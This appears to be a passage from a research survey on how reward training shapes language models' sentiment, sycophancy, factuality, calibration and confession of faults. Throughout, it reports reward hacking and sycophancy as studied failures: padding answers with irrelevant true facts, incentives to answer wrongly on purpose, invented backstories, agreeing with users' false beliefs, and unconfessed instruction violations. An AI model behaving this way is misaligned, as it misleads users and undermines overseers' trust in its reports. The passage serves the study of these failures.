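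Such a clean comparison needs a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues had none for summaries, so they used GPT-4 to choose between DPO's summaries and PPO's. DPO won 47% of the time when they prompted GPT-4 to say which summary was better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, so their overall winner differed from GPT-4's under the first prompt.

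Other researchers have reused the sentiment test for the same reason. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) modifies DPO to account for how much better the preferred text is, which a sentiment classifier can measure for every pair. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) controls the KL divergence token by token and reports higher reward than DPO at low KL. The two papers use different classifiers, so "positive" doesn't mean exactly the same thing in both.

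All these tests measure success by the classifier's score, and their prompts are reviews, the kind of text where a sentiment classifier should be most reliable. The results show how efficiently a method raises a given score, but not whether readers would find the text happier. A more efficient method applied to the Amazon classifier and book excerpts would presumably still produce hotel reviews, but with a lower KL divergence.

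### The wedding parties

In a well-known story about over-optimised sentiment, a model turned everything into a wedding. The story comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who writes as Janus. Janus heard it from Paul Christiano, who took part in the OpenAI sentiment experiments, and introduces the retelling with "It was something like this".

According to the post, researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever prompt the model then received, its story ended up at a wedding party. The transition was usually reasonable, but at least once the model ended the current story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano said that the researchers had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and that he knew of no further investigation at OpenAI.

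This is a second-hand anecdote, and the post includes no samples, training settings or counts. The setup resembles that of Ziegler and colleagues, who also used fiction, but none of their published samples of positive continuations contains a wedding.

The story is still plausible, because it requires only a small flaw in the reward model. Suppose a wedding scores half a point more than a family reunion. At $\beta = 0.1$, optimal tuning multiplies the odds of a wedding over a reunion by $e^5$, or about 148, and weddings gain in the same way over every other happy event that scores a little lower. The KL penalty may not prevent this, because a change of theme can add as little KL as a change of tone. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed would be enough to put a theme in every continuation, even if it originally appeared in only one in 22,000.

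Janus suggests that the section break may be an example of power-seeking, because it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. A simpler explanation seems sufficient. If a wedding scores highly and the current story can't easily lead to one, starting a new story scores higher than continuing the old one.

Better documentation exists for a similar case, which the post also describes. In an OpenAI paper on summarisation, a policy over-optimised against a reward model learned from human feedback squeezed posts of all kinds into one template, complete with recurring misspellings. That policy wasn't trained on sentiment, but its published outputs show that this sort of collapse does happen. (Much of the post concerns another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and Janus later added a correction that this model had probably not been trained with RLHF. The correction doesn't affect the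 wedding story.)

### Rewarding the user's reply

When the reward is user sentiment, the model has to get a happier response from the user, and writing happier text is no longer enough by itself. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried this reward in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, using small chatbots that predate today's assistants.

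The researchers put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user input and chatbot response. They scored users' replies with DeepMoji, a model that predicts which of 64 emojis would go with a text. They weighted each emoji by how positive it was and used the weighted sum as the sentiment reward. Other rewards were based on the number of words the user typed, the length of the conversation, and laughter, measured by how many times the user wrote "ha". One reward depended only on the chatbot, which earned half a point for using a question word and another half for a question mark.

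The researchers trained new chatbots on these stored conversations, without any contact with live users, then put them online and had 90 paid participants talk to them and rate them. Each rating covered quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, with up to 7 points for each. The table gives results for chatbots that each trained on a single reward:

| Reward | Quality (of 7) | Empathy (of 7) | Total (of 35) |
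|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's replies | 2.47 | 3.23 | 15.40 ± 1.49 |
| Asking questions | 2.29 | 2.60 | 14.71 ± 1.63 |
| Words typed by the user | 2.11 | 2.55 | 13.70 ± 1.44 |
| Users' up and down votes | 2.14 | 2.42 | 13.00 ± 1.65 |
| Laughter | 1.96 | 3.20 | 12.98 ± 1.60 |

Sentiment performed best, but the margins of error overlap, and 2.47 out of 7 is a poor score for quality. Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals of enjoyment are a more scalable source of feedback than votes, which users rarely cast. According to a footnote, the trained chatbots drew more positive reactions than the model they started from but did not get higher quality ratings. The researchers attribute this to rewards that don't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

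Without the KL penalty, chatbots trained on the combined rewards asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, in phrases such as "where did you say to me?". This behaviour earned the only reward that didn't require the user's cooperation. With the penalty, the chatbots spoke realistic English and became more polite, cheerful and supportive. Ziegler and colleagues later adopted a KL constraint from this line of work.

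Jaques and colleagues regard the chatbots' cheerful manner as a success, and for small talk it may be one. But their measure of supportive language counts phrases such as "you're right" and "you'll be fine" whether or not they are true, so the experiment can't distinguish support from sycophancy. The chatbots could also barely hold a conversation, so they had little opportunity to mislead anyone about facts.

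The rewards didn't always produce the behaviour they were named after. The chatbot trained to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful, and the one trained to get longer replies became very polite but wasn't the best at getting them. Jaques and colleagues suspect that 14,000 exchanges were too few for it to learn how to get long replies.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Real conversations are slow and expensive to collect. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human with a language model that plays a user. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the reply would make this user feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The final emotion score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

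The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 scenarios such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. Its average emotion score on their main test rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that failed, with a score below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test. The trained model's general abilities changed little. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, and its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0.

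Part of the gain may be specific to the simulator, because the same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing. The trained model improved less on everyday chit-chat, from 37.8 to 62.1. With a more reserved and demanding simulated user, it scored 59.6 instead of 79.2. A model trained with the demanding user from the start scored only 44.7 on this harder test. Wang and colleagues think such a user gives too little encouragement for a weak model to discover what works.

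They call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score through set reasoning steps. This makes the score easier to inspect than the output of an ordinary reward model, but it doesn't verify that a person would feel the same way. To support the simulator's realism, they cite strong correlations between its scores and both a psychological questionnaire about relationships and ratings of empathy in individual replies. These correlations are useful evidence about ordinary replies but weaker evidence about replies from a model trained to raise the score, since Gao and colleagues showed that a proxy can stop tracking its target under such training.

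Training also changed the kind of support the model gave. Praise became much more common, and so did what the researchers class as deep empathy, which rose more than eightfold in the best model. Advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. On a scale from −5 for offering solutions to +5 for offering empathy, the two models trained to think before replying moved from far on the solution side to about +4. Wang and colleagues interpret this as progress from shallow solutions to real empathy, and two results give that view some support. The little remaining advice began to improve the simulated user's mood instead of lowering it, and a language model acting as judge rated the trained models' suggestions as better than the original model's.

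Whether less advice is better depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel may well find advice irritating. The woman with the late visa application needs to know whether to buy the tickets, however she feels at the end of the chat. The model's instructions were to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, with no mention of accuracy. The tests of general ability covered mathematics, coding and following instructions, so they would not have shown whether the model had become more likely to agree with users' mistakes.

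The category of deep empathy raises a related problem. It includes replies that agree with the user's view through self-disclosure and replies in which the supporter shares a personal story. A human supporter can do this honestly, but a language model that tells a user about its own painful break-up has invented it, and the simulated user's mood could still improve.

Models trained without a written thinking step tended to settle on safe, generic reassurance such as "I'm here for you". With PPO, their training also underwent what Wang and colleagues call a "catastrophic collapse". The model scored 56.7 on a sample of 30 test conversations, compared with 79.7 with the thinking step. The researchers found that longer replies didn't explain the better models' gains. No comparable check exists for praise, which is harder to rule out as a shortcut because a compliment can be both deserved and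 pleasant.

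## Experiments that train models to be trustworthy

No classifier can tell from a text alone whether the text deserves belief, so researchers who want to train a trustworthy model have to score something else, and their choices vary widely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) uses "trustworthy" for models that follow human preferences and don't disclose private information inappropriately. The experiments in this section concern whether people should believe what a model tells them. They reward a listener's correct decision to believe an answer, claims that match a source, confidence that matches accuracy, or the admission of faults.

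### A listener who has to decide

Wang and colleagues based the model's reward on a simulated user's mood, whether or not the replies were accurate. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) also simulated a listener, but they combined the listener's reaction with an answer key. They wanted listeners who don't know the correct answer to be able to tell from the model's manner whether to accept its answer.

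The researchers took 10,000 trivia questions with known answers and sampled ten replies to each from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked for one or two sentences that reflected how confident the model was and why. Another copy of Mistral-7B acted as the listener. It was told to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to accept an answer only if it sounded confident. When the listener could see the answers, it accepted most of those it would have given too, so the researchers blanked out the answer in each reply and left only the phrasing. A reply counted as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66, the median in the training data.

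Each reply then falls into one of four cases:

| Answer | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Joint best |
| Wrong | Rejects | Joint best |
| Right | Rejects | Third |
| Wrong | Accepts | Worst |

The ranking produces five kinds of preference pair, and the researchers used 2,757 pairs of each kind for DPO. The only surprising kind ranks a hesitant wrong answer above a hesitant right one, because hesitation is appropriate when the answer is wrong. Taken literally, this rewards a model for deliberately answering incorrectly and then sounding unsure.

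The scoring scheme from the researchers' later study with people shows how large the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers could be. It gives 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −0.5 for rejecting a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. If a model is 60% likely to be right, a convincing answer earns 0.2 points on average and an unconvincing one earns 0.1. An answer that the model knows is wrong, delivered unconvincingly, earns a full point. There is little sign that the trained models gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, Mistral-7B was correct on 60% of the questions it answered, compared with 59% before. The training pairs came from the original model's ordinary replies, which presumably contained few deliberate mistakes.

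Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a second set of models on correctness alone to find out what the listener contributes. In this training, a right answer always ranked above a wrong one, however it sounded. In the results below, "separation" (AUROC) is the chance that the listener finds a random right answer more acceptable than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the listener's probability of accepting and the share of answers that were right.

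| Model and training | Separation | Calibration error | Accepted answers that were right | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.54 | 0.15 | 56% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 63% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B, LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 69% | 25% |
| Llama3-70B, untrained | 0.53 | 0.27 | 58% | 13% |
| Llama3-70B, correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 78% | 12% |
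| Llama3-70B, LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 84% | 33% |

The untrained models sounded about equally sure whether they were right or wrong. Training on correctness alone helped somewhat, and adding the listener helped much more.

The last column shows the drawback of this training. The LACIE models learned to say that they didn't know, although every training reply contained an answer. They mostly skipped questions they were likely to get wrong. Before LACIE training, Mistral-7B had correctly answered only 33% of the questions it later skipped, against 62% of the rest. But it also skipped some that it could have got right, and its share of correct answers over all questions fell from 55% to 45%. The chat-tuned version of Llama3-70B skipped far fewer questions after LACIE training, only 5%, but its separation was also lower, at 0.70.

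The researchers then tested the Mistral model on people. Five annotators played a trivia game in which a "teammate" supplied the answers, and the researchers excluded any answer that an annotator already knew. The annotators accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the untrained model and 17 of 41 from the LACIE model. They accepted 31 of 37 right answers from the untrained model and 30 of 37 from the LACIE model. This is encouraging, because a crude simulated listener could easily have taught the model cues that people ignore. However, the study had only five annotators. It also didn't test the model trained on correctness alone, so it can't show how much of the benefit to people came from the simulated listener.

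The answer key covers only the short answer, usually one to three words, and not the details the model adds to make it convincing. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues noticed that models often invent a backstory, such as a memory of seeing the film they were asked about in a theatre. If the short answer is right and the backstory persuades the listener, the reply gets the top rank. After training, the model gave more details and was sometimes rude. Asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered correctly, claimed 100% confidence, and gave as its rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh."

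### Claims backed by quotations

Another approach is to show the rater evidence. In the visa example, the rater spotted only 30% of errors, and she would presumably spot more if she could check the answer against the visa office's rules.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to search the web through a text-based browser, save passages and write answers that cite them. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers and could judge accuracy from the passages without doing their own research. The best system used best-of-n sampling with 64 answers per question. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser.

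The system did less well on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. The test counts an answer like "I have no comment" as true.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters. Its software restricts quotations to text that appears in the retrieved page, so the system can't make them up. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Answers passed both tests 80% of the time on factual questions and 67% on questions asking for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward model scores, these figures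 rose to 90% and 80%.

These rates measure how often answers are plausible and supported, but Menick and colleagues warn that a supported claim can be false. GopherCite uses the pages Google Search returns without judging their sources. It has these pages in its context when it writes a claim, but it chooses the quotation afterward, and nothing in the training ensures that the quoted passage is the reason for the claim.

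Suppose a system tells the woman with the late visa application that the office will accept it, and quotes a traveller on a forum who wrote, "Mine was three days late and they took it anyway." The quotation is real, relevant and persuasive, but she would still lose the money for her tickets. Quoting a source makes an error easier to spot if the source contradicts the answer, but may make it harder to spot if the source itself is misleading.

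### Claims that a program checks

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) automated the comparison of answers because human fact-checking is slow. They cite an earlier estimate that professionals need about nine minutes to check one generated biography. For each prompt, they sampled several answers and used GPT-3.5 to split each answer into single claims. A smaller model then checked every claim against the relevant Wikipedia article. They labeled the answer with the larger share of supported claims as preferred, then used DPO to train the model on these preferences.

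This worked well on short biographies and medical questions. With Llama-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, wrong claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0, while correct ones rose from 12.2 to 17.1. Meta's chat version of the model, trained with ordinary RLHF, made 6.4 wrong claims and 19.0 correct ones.

Tian and colleagues also paid people to check samples from an older model, Llama-1, in case training had raised the automatic score without improving accuracy. For biographies, human-judged accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about as much as the automatic score did. For medical answers, it rose by 18 points, while the automatic score rose by 27. Training therefore did improve accuracy, but the automatic score overstated the gain on medical questions.

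The training also unintentionally changed the models' tone. The tuned models used plainer sentences and fewer casual phrases, and some of their biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

A second version of the method doesn't need Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1 answers the question 20 times, and the share of the most common answer becomes the claim's score. This assumes that models tend to answer consistently when they have learned a fact. But a model that has firmly learned a mistake will repeat it in all 20 answers. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the score also doesn't depend on whether the most common answer matches the original claim. If a biography calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a flutist, and the model answers "cello" all 20 times when asked for his instrument, the false claim gets the highest possible score.

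Both versions collect their comparisons once, before training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, work at Meta and score new answers throughout training instead, which puts much more pressure on the proxy. They had to speed up the automatic fact-checker first, from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds. It looks for evidence with Google Search. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the search results support $F$ of them, the reward is

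$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{better than the starting model's answer})$$

The first term is precision, the share of claims that are correct. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero and discourages very short answers, since an answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.5, while one with nine correct claims out of ten scores 0.82. The second term rewards detail. The third term depends on whether a language model judges the new answer to be better overall than the starting model's answer to the same question.

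The paper's most instructive results come from leaving terms out. The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the figures are averages over six tests. GPT-4o judged the wins.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
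| Precision and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail is the most factually accurate, but its answers also lose most often to the starting model's. It had learned to fill its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could get a very high score by reciting one accurate Wikipedia article in response to every question.

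DPO had a similar problem when trained on pairs chosen for their difference in precision. It raised the share of supported claims to 67.8%, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. The researchers had matched the two answers in each pair for length, so a simple preference for short answers doesn't explain this result.

The third term fixes the problem by bringing back an overall preference judgement, with whatever biases the judge has. Chen and colleagues partly guarded against this by using different judges for training and testing, but had no human check. Even their best balanced model made unsupported claims about a third of the time, and on biographies more than half of its claims were unsupported.

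Other recent work improves the comparisons used for training. If an answer is preferred because most of it is accurate, DPO also makes its mistakes more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence and trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses yes-or-no factuality labels to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is not the factual one. For summaries, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds preference pairs from several automatic metrics because no single metric is reliable.

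### Confidence that matches accuracy

Since a third of the claims may still be unsupported after such training, it would help if the model also gave its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains for this directly. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between $q$ and that outcome.

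Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The honest report pays best. This holds for any chance $p$ of being right, because the average reward simplifies to

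$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second part is smallest when the model's confidence is honest ($q = p$). The reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, more than the −0.24 that an honest answer at 60% confidence would earn on average. LACIE's ranking has the same loophole, and Damani and colleagues say that earlier methods that optimised only for calibration had it too.

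The logarithmic score also gives the highest expected score for reporting honest confidence in any given answer, but its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the Brier score in this reward, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right.

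Preference data, by contrast, can reward a model for claiming certainty whether or not it is right. If a rater can't check an answer and prefers a copy marked "certain" to one marked "60% sure" 80% of the time, the reward gap is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, optimal tuning then multiplies the odds of claiming certainty by $4^{10}$, about a million, whether the answer was right 60% of the time or 10%. Real raters may be less consistent, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the poor calibration of chat models to preference data that penalise hedging.

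A plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not much better, because it ignores the model's stated confidence and never penalizes a wild guess. Damani and colleagues compared this reward with their own by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

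| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration became much better on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty barely changed its calibration error (0.34), so the improvement came mainly from the reward. On six other tests, the error fell by about half to 0.21, which is still large. On questions like these, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be right.

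A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence is of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and reports 62% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Its Brier score would be 0.24, and the trained model's was only slightly better at 0.21. The trained model's separation of right from wrong answers was 0.69, against 0.50 for the model trained on correctness alone, so its confidence carried some information, but much less than a calibration error of 0.03 might suggest.

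### Admitting faults

All the methods so far score the answer the user sees. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that adds a second output, called a confession. After answering, the model is instructed to list everything the answer should have complied with, assess whether it did, and mention any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. Willison's blog (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and keep what it gained by misbehaving.

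In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In the confession, it reported that it had tried to meet the required lengths and failed.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including cheating on tests and making up facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

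In one test, OpenAI deliberately used a weaker model that was easy to fool to reward both a model's answers and its confessions. The answers over-optimised as usual, scoring higher with the weak judge and lower with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that describing what happened, with evidence, is generally easier than constructing a coherent false account. This might not remain true for more capable models or under heavier training, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with relatively little computation and data.

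Training with confessions needs no labels showing whether the model really complied, which is a considerable advantage. However, the judge can reward only reports that it finds convincing, and the proof by Friedl and colleagues also applies here, so feedback on behaviour can't guarantee that a report is honest. The separation of the two rewards is also fragile, because if developers used confessions to decide which answers to punish, training would discourage confession.

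Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training is therefore more useful against cutting corners than against mistakes the model is unaware of. For example, a model that wrongly believes the visa office accepts late applications can sincerely report that it did nothing wrong.

### The outside information each method needs

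| Method | Outside information used in training | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| LACIE | An answer key, and a model of the listener | Questions with short, known answers |
| WebGPT and GopherCite | Web pages, and people who judge whether they support the answer | Questions that a reliable page settles |
| Tian and colleagues, Wikipedia version | Wikipedia, and a model that checks claims | Topics with a good article |
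| Tian and colleagues, consistency version | None about the facts | Any factual claim |
| Chen and colleagues | Search results, a model that checks claims, and a judge of overall quality | Claims that a web search can confirm |
| Damani and colleagues | An answer key | Questions with a clear right answer |
| OpenAI's confessions | A judge model, and no labels of what really happened | Any task with instructions |

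Comparing the two versions of factuality tuning shows fairly directly how much outside information helps, because their training was otherwise the same. On medical questions, Llama-2 started with 6.8 wrong claims per answer. Training on Wikipedia checks reduced this to 3.5, and training on the model's own consistency reduced it to 4.8. With Llama-1, the Wikipedia version reduced wrong claims from 6.3 to 4.5, but the consistency version increased them to 6.9. Training on a model's own consistency can therefore help, but Tian and colleagues got more reliable results with Wikipedia.

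Methods that need an answer key are useful to the extent that their training carries over to other questions, and it doesn't always. Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason step by step, with the company's ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3. The share of supported claims was ten percentage points lower for R1, and they suspect that its training concentrated on mathematics and code. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse on other tests.

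Rewarding how models express confidence seems to carry over better to new tests. The Brier-score model's calibration error halved on tests it hadn't been trained for. LACIE's Mistral model, trained only on trivia, gave truthful answers to 55% of TruthfulQA's questions, compared with 27% before training and 39% after training on correctness alone, though the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. But these tests have answer keys, so they show only that the training's effect carries over to other checkable questions.

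## Experiments that train one property and measure another

The experiments so far mostly tested models on the property the researchers had trained. Training can also change properties the researchers did not target. A model trained on raters' preferences to be more helpful may also leak more secrets, and one trained to sound kind may make more factual errors.

### One kind of training, five tests

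Li and colleagues trained four small models on general-purpose preferences and then ran their five trustworthiness tests on them. The models were Llama-7B and three models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The training data were about 100,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

The training had two stages. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then trained one copy of the result with PPO and another with DPO. They tested the models before training and after each stage, so they could see when each score changed:

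| Property | What the test counts | Overall change | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | "No" when asked if a wrongful act is wrong (lower is better) | 31% better | Imitation, then further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Stereotypical bias | "Yes" when asked to agree with a stereotype | 150% worse | Mostly imitation |
| Truthfulness | Correct choices on TruthfulQA | 25% worse | Mostly imitation |
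| Privacy | Disclosures of information marked as private | 12% worse | Mostly PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Worst score among five continuations of a prompt | No clear change | Slight rise from imitation, slight fall from PPO and DPO |

The percentages are relative changes, averaged over the four models and both algorithms. For example, the share of wrongful acts that the models failed to classify as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO.

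The two largest harms, to bias and truthfulness, came mostly from the imitation stage, where the model sees only chosen replies and has no reward to maximise. These results are therefore weak evidence about over-optimisation, although they count against the pipeline as a whole.

The toxicity result shows how the two training stages can have opposite effects. Li and colleagues ran a toxicity detector over the training data and found that 5.7% of the chosen replies were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model that imitates the chosen replies picks up some toxicity from them. Comparison training then pushes the model away from the rejected replies, which are more often highly toxic.

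Privacy is the clearest case of harm from the comparisons themselves. One sample prompt includes an instruction that phone numbers are private. The user lists four people's numbers and then asks for one of them, and the model gives it. Li and colleagues suggest that preference data make models more likely to comply with the latest request without teaching them why privacy matters. Because the user already has the number, the test measures whether the model follows an instruction, not whether a stranger could extract a secret.

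To find out which training examples caused the changes, the researchers used influence functions. These estimate how the loss $L$ on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted for slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The gradients describe how each example would change the model's parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical for models of this size, so the researchers approximated it. For PPO, they traced influence only as far as the reward model. They also picked out training examples that looked harmful to them, and the estimated scores mostly matched their intuition. They suggest removing such examples from the data but did not retrain a model without them, which would have been a much stronger test.

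### A habit of saying yes

The bias and ethics tests both use yes-or-no answers. Agreeing with a stereotype counts as bias, while agreeing that an act such as peeking at another student's exam is wrong counts as good ethics. A model that became more likely to say yes would therefore look both more ethical and more biased, even if its treatment of morality and groups of people hadn't changed. Li and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, so the following check is a calculation from their published averages, not one of their findings.

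Before training, the models answered yes for 43% of the wrongful acts and fewer than 40% of the stereotypes. After PPO or DPO, they answered yes for about 61% of the wrongful acts and more than 80% of the stereotypes. Both increases are consistent with a greater tendency to answer yes regardless of the question. That tendency could account for the whole improvement in ethics, since a model that ignored the question and answered yes 61% of the time would have improved as much.

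Ignoring the question explains the bias result less well. A model that ignored the question would agree with stereotypes and condemn wrongful acts equally often, but the trained models agreed with stereotypes more often. The timing doesn't quite fit either, because bias rose mostly during imitation while the ethics score kept improving afterwards. Perhaps the models became especially willing to agree with a user's claims. This is close to sycophancy, which is how Li and colleagues explain the bias result.

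The scoring may also exaggerate the change. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded only each model's most likely answer. If a model's probability of saying yes rose from 49% to 51% on every stereotype, its bias score would rise from 0 to 100%. A small shift in wording habits could therefore produce much of the 150% change.

All 983 acts in the ethics test were wrongful, so a model that condemned every act would get a perfect score. Including harmless acts would have been a simple control. Until someone tests these models on harmless acts too, the 31% improvement is weak evidence that they recognise wrongdoing better.

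A yes habit can't explain the fall in truthfulness, because the truthfulness test asked models to repeat the correct answer from four or five options. But models this small can have trouble with that format. One published sample answer gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one, and before training, Pythia-1.4B failed to repeat any option on 8% of questions. The paper doesn't report this rate for the trained models, so some of the lost accuracy might come from models starting to answer in their own words.

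Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy in the areas where they saw harm. This argument is weak because comparing finished models of different sizes doesn't show how a large model would respond to this training. Their results are best read as evidence about small models that had no previous training as assistants.

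### Warm replies and wrong answers

Ibrahim and colleagues took larger models already trained as assistants and trained them for a single trait, warmth. They started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, balanced across factual questions, creative writing, advice and other requests. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving the facts, and they checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

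They then trained five models to imitate the warm replies: two versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference learning, so no rater compared replies and there was no reward or KL penalty. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2 to calculate whether a reply was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

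The test questions had definite answers. The researchers took 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative), and added 125 about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

Warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tests. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues' summary of the work, most models reject the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model replied that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

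The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user sounded sad, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.24. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. In a separate comparison, when users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the error rate of warm models was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

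### Where "+10 to +30" comes from

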